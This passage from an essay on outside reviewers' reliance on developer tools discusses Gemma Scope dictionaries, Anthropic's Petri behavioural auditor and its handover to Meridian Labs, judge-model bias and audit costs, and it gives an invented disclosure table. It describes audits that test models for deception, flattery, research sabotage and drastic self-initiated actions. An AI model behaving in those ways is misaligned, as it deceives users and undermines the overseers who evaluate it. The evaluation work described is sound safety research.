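Builders could fill some gaps with very little effort. The Qwen Team could publish the single number it used as a cut-off to filter out large activations. Every builder could state which settings a loader must apply, which tokens were excluded from training, and how well each dictionary reconstructs code, chats and agent transcripts. Only measuring reconstruction would need any computing, and far less than training did.

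A project on AI evaluations gives an idea of what a shared format costs. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard called Eval Cards. The coalition had already built a data standard for evaluation results, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had adopted. One reason for the work is that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark when nobody records the test conditions. Interpretability results have the same problem when nobody records the dictionary, layer and prompts used.

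Documentation lets a reviewer judge the risk of depending on a component, but it doesn't remove the dependence. Builders can't document blind spots they don't know about, and a description of closed training text is a poor substitute for the text itself.

### Petri and its new maintainer

Outside reviewers also depend on developers' tools for testing what models do. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that safety gains up to then had come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and good software design, not from interpretability. Petri is a behavioural testing tool that its developer gave to another organisation, which developers rarely do.

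Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025, after developing it partly through its fellowship programme. A researcher writes a short scenario, and an "auditor" model uses it to invent a user, simulate software tools and hold a conversation with the model being tested. If the model refuses, the auditor can go back and try another approach. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it on traits such as deception and flattery. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

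In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. Anthropic said the move would help keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now presents the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, based on Anthropic's work.

| Component | Under Anthropic | Under Meridian Labs |
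|---|---|---|
| Framework underneath | Inspect, from AISI | Inspect |
| Built-in scenarios | 111 at launch, 181 by January 2026 | More than 170 |
| Scoring dimensions | 36 at launch | 38 |
| Models in the example commands | Claude as auditor | Claude as auditor and judge |

The similar totals suggest that much of Anthropic's material carried over with the code. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) calls the scenarios and scoring rules examples rather than recommendations, and invites users to write their own. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and asked outsiders to contribute more.

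The wording of the scenarios affects the results. For the second version, Anthropic rewrote existing scenarios and added a filter to make the tests more realistic. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more ordinary material, so some models missed them. A reviewer who saw only the scores might have thought those models had become safer.

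Petri's users choose the auditor and judge models for each run, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest judge available. But its example commands use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and one includes three Claude models among those it tests. Someone who copied that command would have Claude models question Claude models and grade their answers. The examples in Anthropic's *Core Concepts*, written before the handover, also used a Claude auditor.

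*Petri* reports slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. To reduce the effect, Anthropic used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges and averaged over all 25 pairs. For the second version, it used two auditors and three judges, again from three companies. Outside users may not use several models. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes 160 audits of a Gemini model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The researchers also cross-checked transcripts with OpenAI's Codex and read some themselves.

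A second judge is cheap because the judge reads each transcript only once. The auditor rereads the conversation at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and ignore rollbacks. Over the default maximum of 30 turns the auditor reads:

`1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens`

For 170 scenarios, that comes to about 79 million tokens, or about $240 at an assumed $3 per million, excluding the cost of the other models and the auditor's output. A judge reads 30,000 tokens per scenario, about a fifteenth as much, so adding a judge from another company is one of the cheapest improvements a reviewer can make, though research on correlated judges suggests that it won't remove every shared error.

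It is unclear who funds Meridian. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's documentation for Petri lists a funder. That isn't evidence that Anthropic pays for the work, but until Meridian discloses its funding, a reviewer can say little about its independence beyond the fact that a non-profit maintains the code.

The handover still has practical benefits, because Anthropic no longer decides alone when to change the tool or whether to maintain it, and rival developers may be more willing to use it. Other people were already free to build on the code, as *A multi agent extension for Petri* shows. But researchers who use the built-in scenarios and copy the example command still take their idea of misbehaviour mostly from Anthropic's list, and their scores from Anthropic's model. They can change both without waiting for a new maintainer.

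### Whether openness is enough

There is a good case that dependence does little harm. No university was likely to train its own version of Gemma Scope. Without the release, most of the studies that use it would have covered a smaller model or a single layer, or would not have been done at all.

Groups that share a tool also share corrections to it. After Delisle and Tan found that very large activations distort the rankings of latents, everyone who used an affected dictionary could apply the fix. If 50 groups had trained private dictionaries, each would have had to discover the problem itself.

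Outsiders have been good at finding faults, too. Open weights allowed Karne to find them in feature labels and Minder and colleagues to find them in crosscoders. Developers have also published unfavorable results about their own tools, including DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with probes.

Anthropic did the same with Petri. It showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use of its coding tool, and asked which was more realistic. On scenarios about cheating at programming tasks, the judge picked the audit transcript only 4.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would have picked it about half the time.

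But these successes mostly involve faults that were affordable to find. If n groups are able to run a test, and each has a probability q of running it and noticing the fault, then:

`chance that someone finds the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ`

If q is 2%, an invented value, the chance is about 98% when 200 groups can run the test and about 6% when only three can. Releasing the weights greatly increases n for a test that takes an afternoon on one processor. It increases n much less for a test that requires retraining a whole suite on different text, and not at all for a test that requires the developer's private data.

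Anthropic's realism study illustrates this limit. The figure rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor got real system prompts, tools and codebases. Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that uses such material. A developer has this material for its own products, while an outsider may have the same code but no realistic material to use with it.

Free software also needs people to keep it working. Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests, saves researchers from running unmaintained code from individual projects, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. Jay, who leads the project's technology and standards work, explains that AISI pays Arcadia Impact under a contract to maintain the collection. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* lists work that people still have to do when using Petri, such as choosing the judge and reviewing its scores.

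Independent organisations on this scale are expensive. Transluce, which builds its own evaluation tools, set a fundraising target of $11 million for one year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for outside audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The full $13 million would be about $930,000 a person, though the budget may cover more than a year. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University says evaluators need a viable business model and that the problem is partly money.

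Outsiders also can't tell how many unfavourable results developers withhold. The published ones show that some researchers at these companies are candid, but their employers can change what they let them publish.

So the two sides are largely talking about different faults. Openness helps expose bad labels, loading errors and misleading latents, because many people can test for them. It is much less useful for finding gaps in closed training text or behaviour that appears only in a company's own products. A reviewer should worry about dependence mainly when one of these last two problems could make the claim wrong.

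### A disclosure statement

Readers can't make that judgement unless researchers disclose what they took from a developer. Some organisations already disclose their financial ties in useful detail. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $600,000 for computing in July 2026. elizabethbarnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that labs give METR free access to models. METR also accepts donations from individual lab employees, but excludes senior decision-makers and keeps the total below half of its funding.

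A study that uses released tools can fit the equivalent on one page. This example is for an invented study, with invented results, of whether a model defers to users who say they are doctors.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Gemma 3 1B's chat version, removing one latent makes the model challenge a self-described doctor's bad advice more often. We make no claim about other models. |
| Model | Google released it. The supplement gives the exact revision and file fingerprints. |
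| Dictionary and settings | Gemma Scope 2, layer 13, 262k latents, medium L0. Google DeepMind built it and recommends these settings. We found a similar latent with 65k latents. |
| Dictionary's training data | Mostly closed text. We don't know how much medical conversation it contains, and we depend on it for the exact latent we name. |
| Our substitute | We trained a 16k dictionary on public medical chats, which took 14 hours on one A100. It uses a similar training objective, so it may share some blind spots. |
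| Labels | A Gemini model wrote "medical professionals". Two of us labelled the latent without seeing this and wrote "user claims expertise". It is also active for lawyers. |
| Software and hosting | SAELens and Neuronpedia. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia. We kept local copies of all files. |
| Test data | We wrote 200 prompts and 20 Petri scenarios, and used none of Petri's built-in ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were the judges and disagreed on three scenarios. We read all 20 transcripts. |
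| Results | The model challenged bad advice on 41% of our prompts. This rose to 52% without DeepMind's latent, 49% without the closest latent in our dictionary, and 42% without a random latent of similar strength. A probe detected the claim to be a doctor in 94% of new prompts, and DeepMind's latent did so in 86%. |
| Research question | We chose it. No developer suggested it or saw a draft. |
| Money and ties | A university grant of $18,000 paid for the work. No developer gave us money, computing credits or early access. One of us was an intern at Google DeepMind in 2025. |
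| Not tested | Layers without a medium-L0 dictionary, larger models, languages other than English, and conversations longer than 30 turns. |
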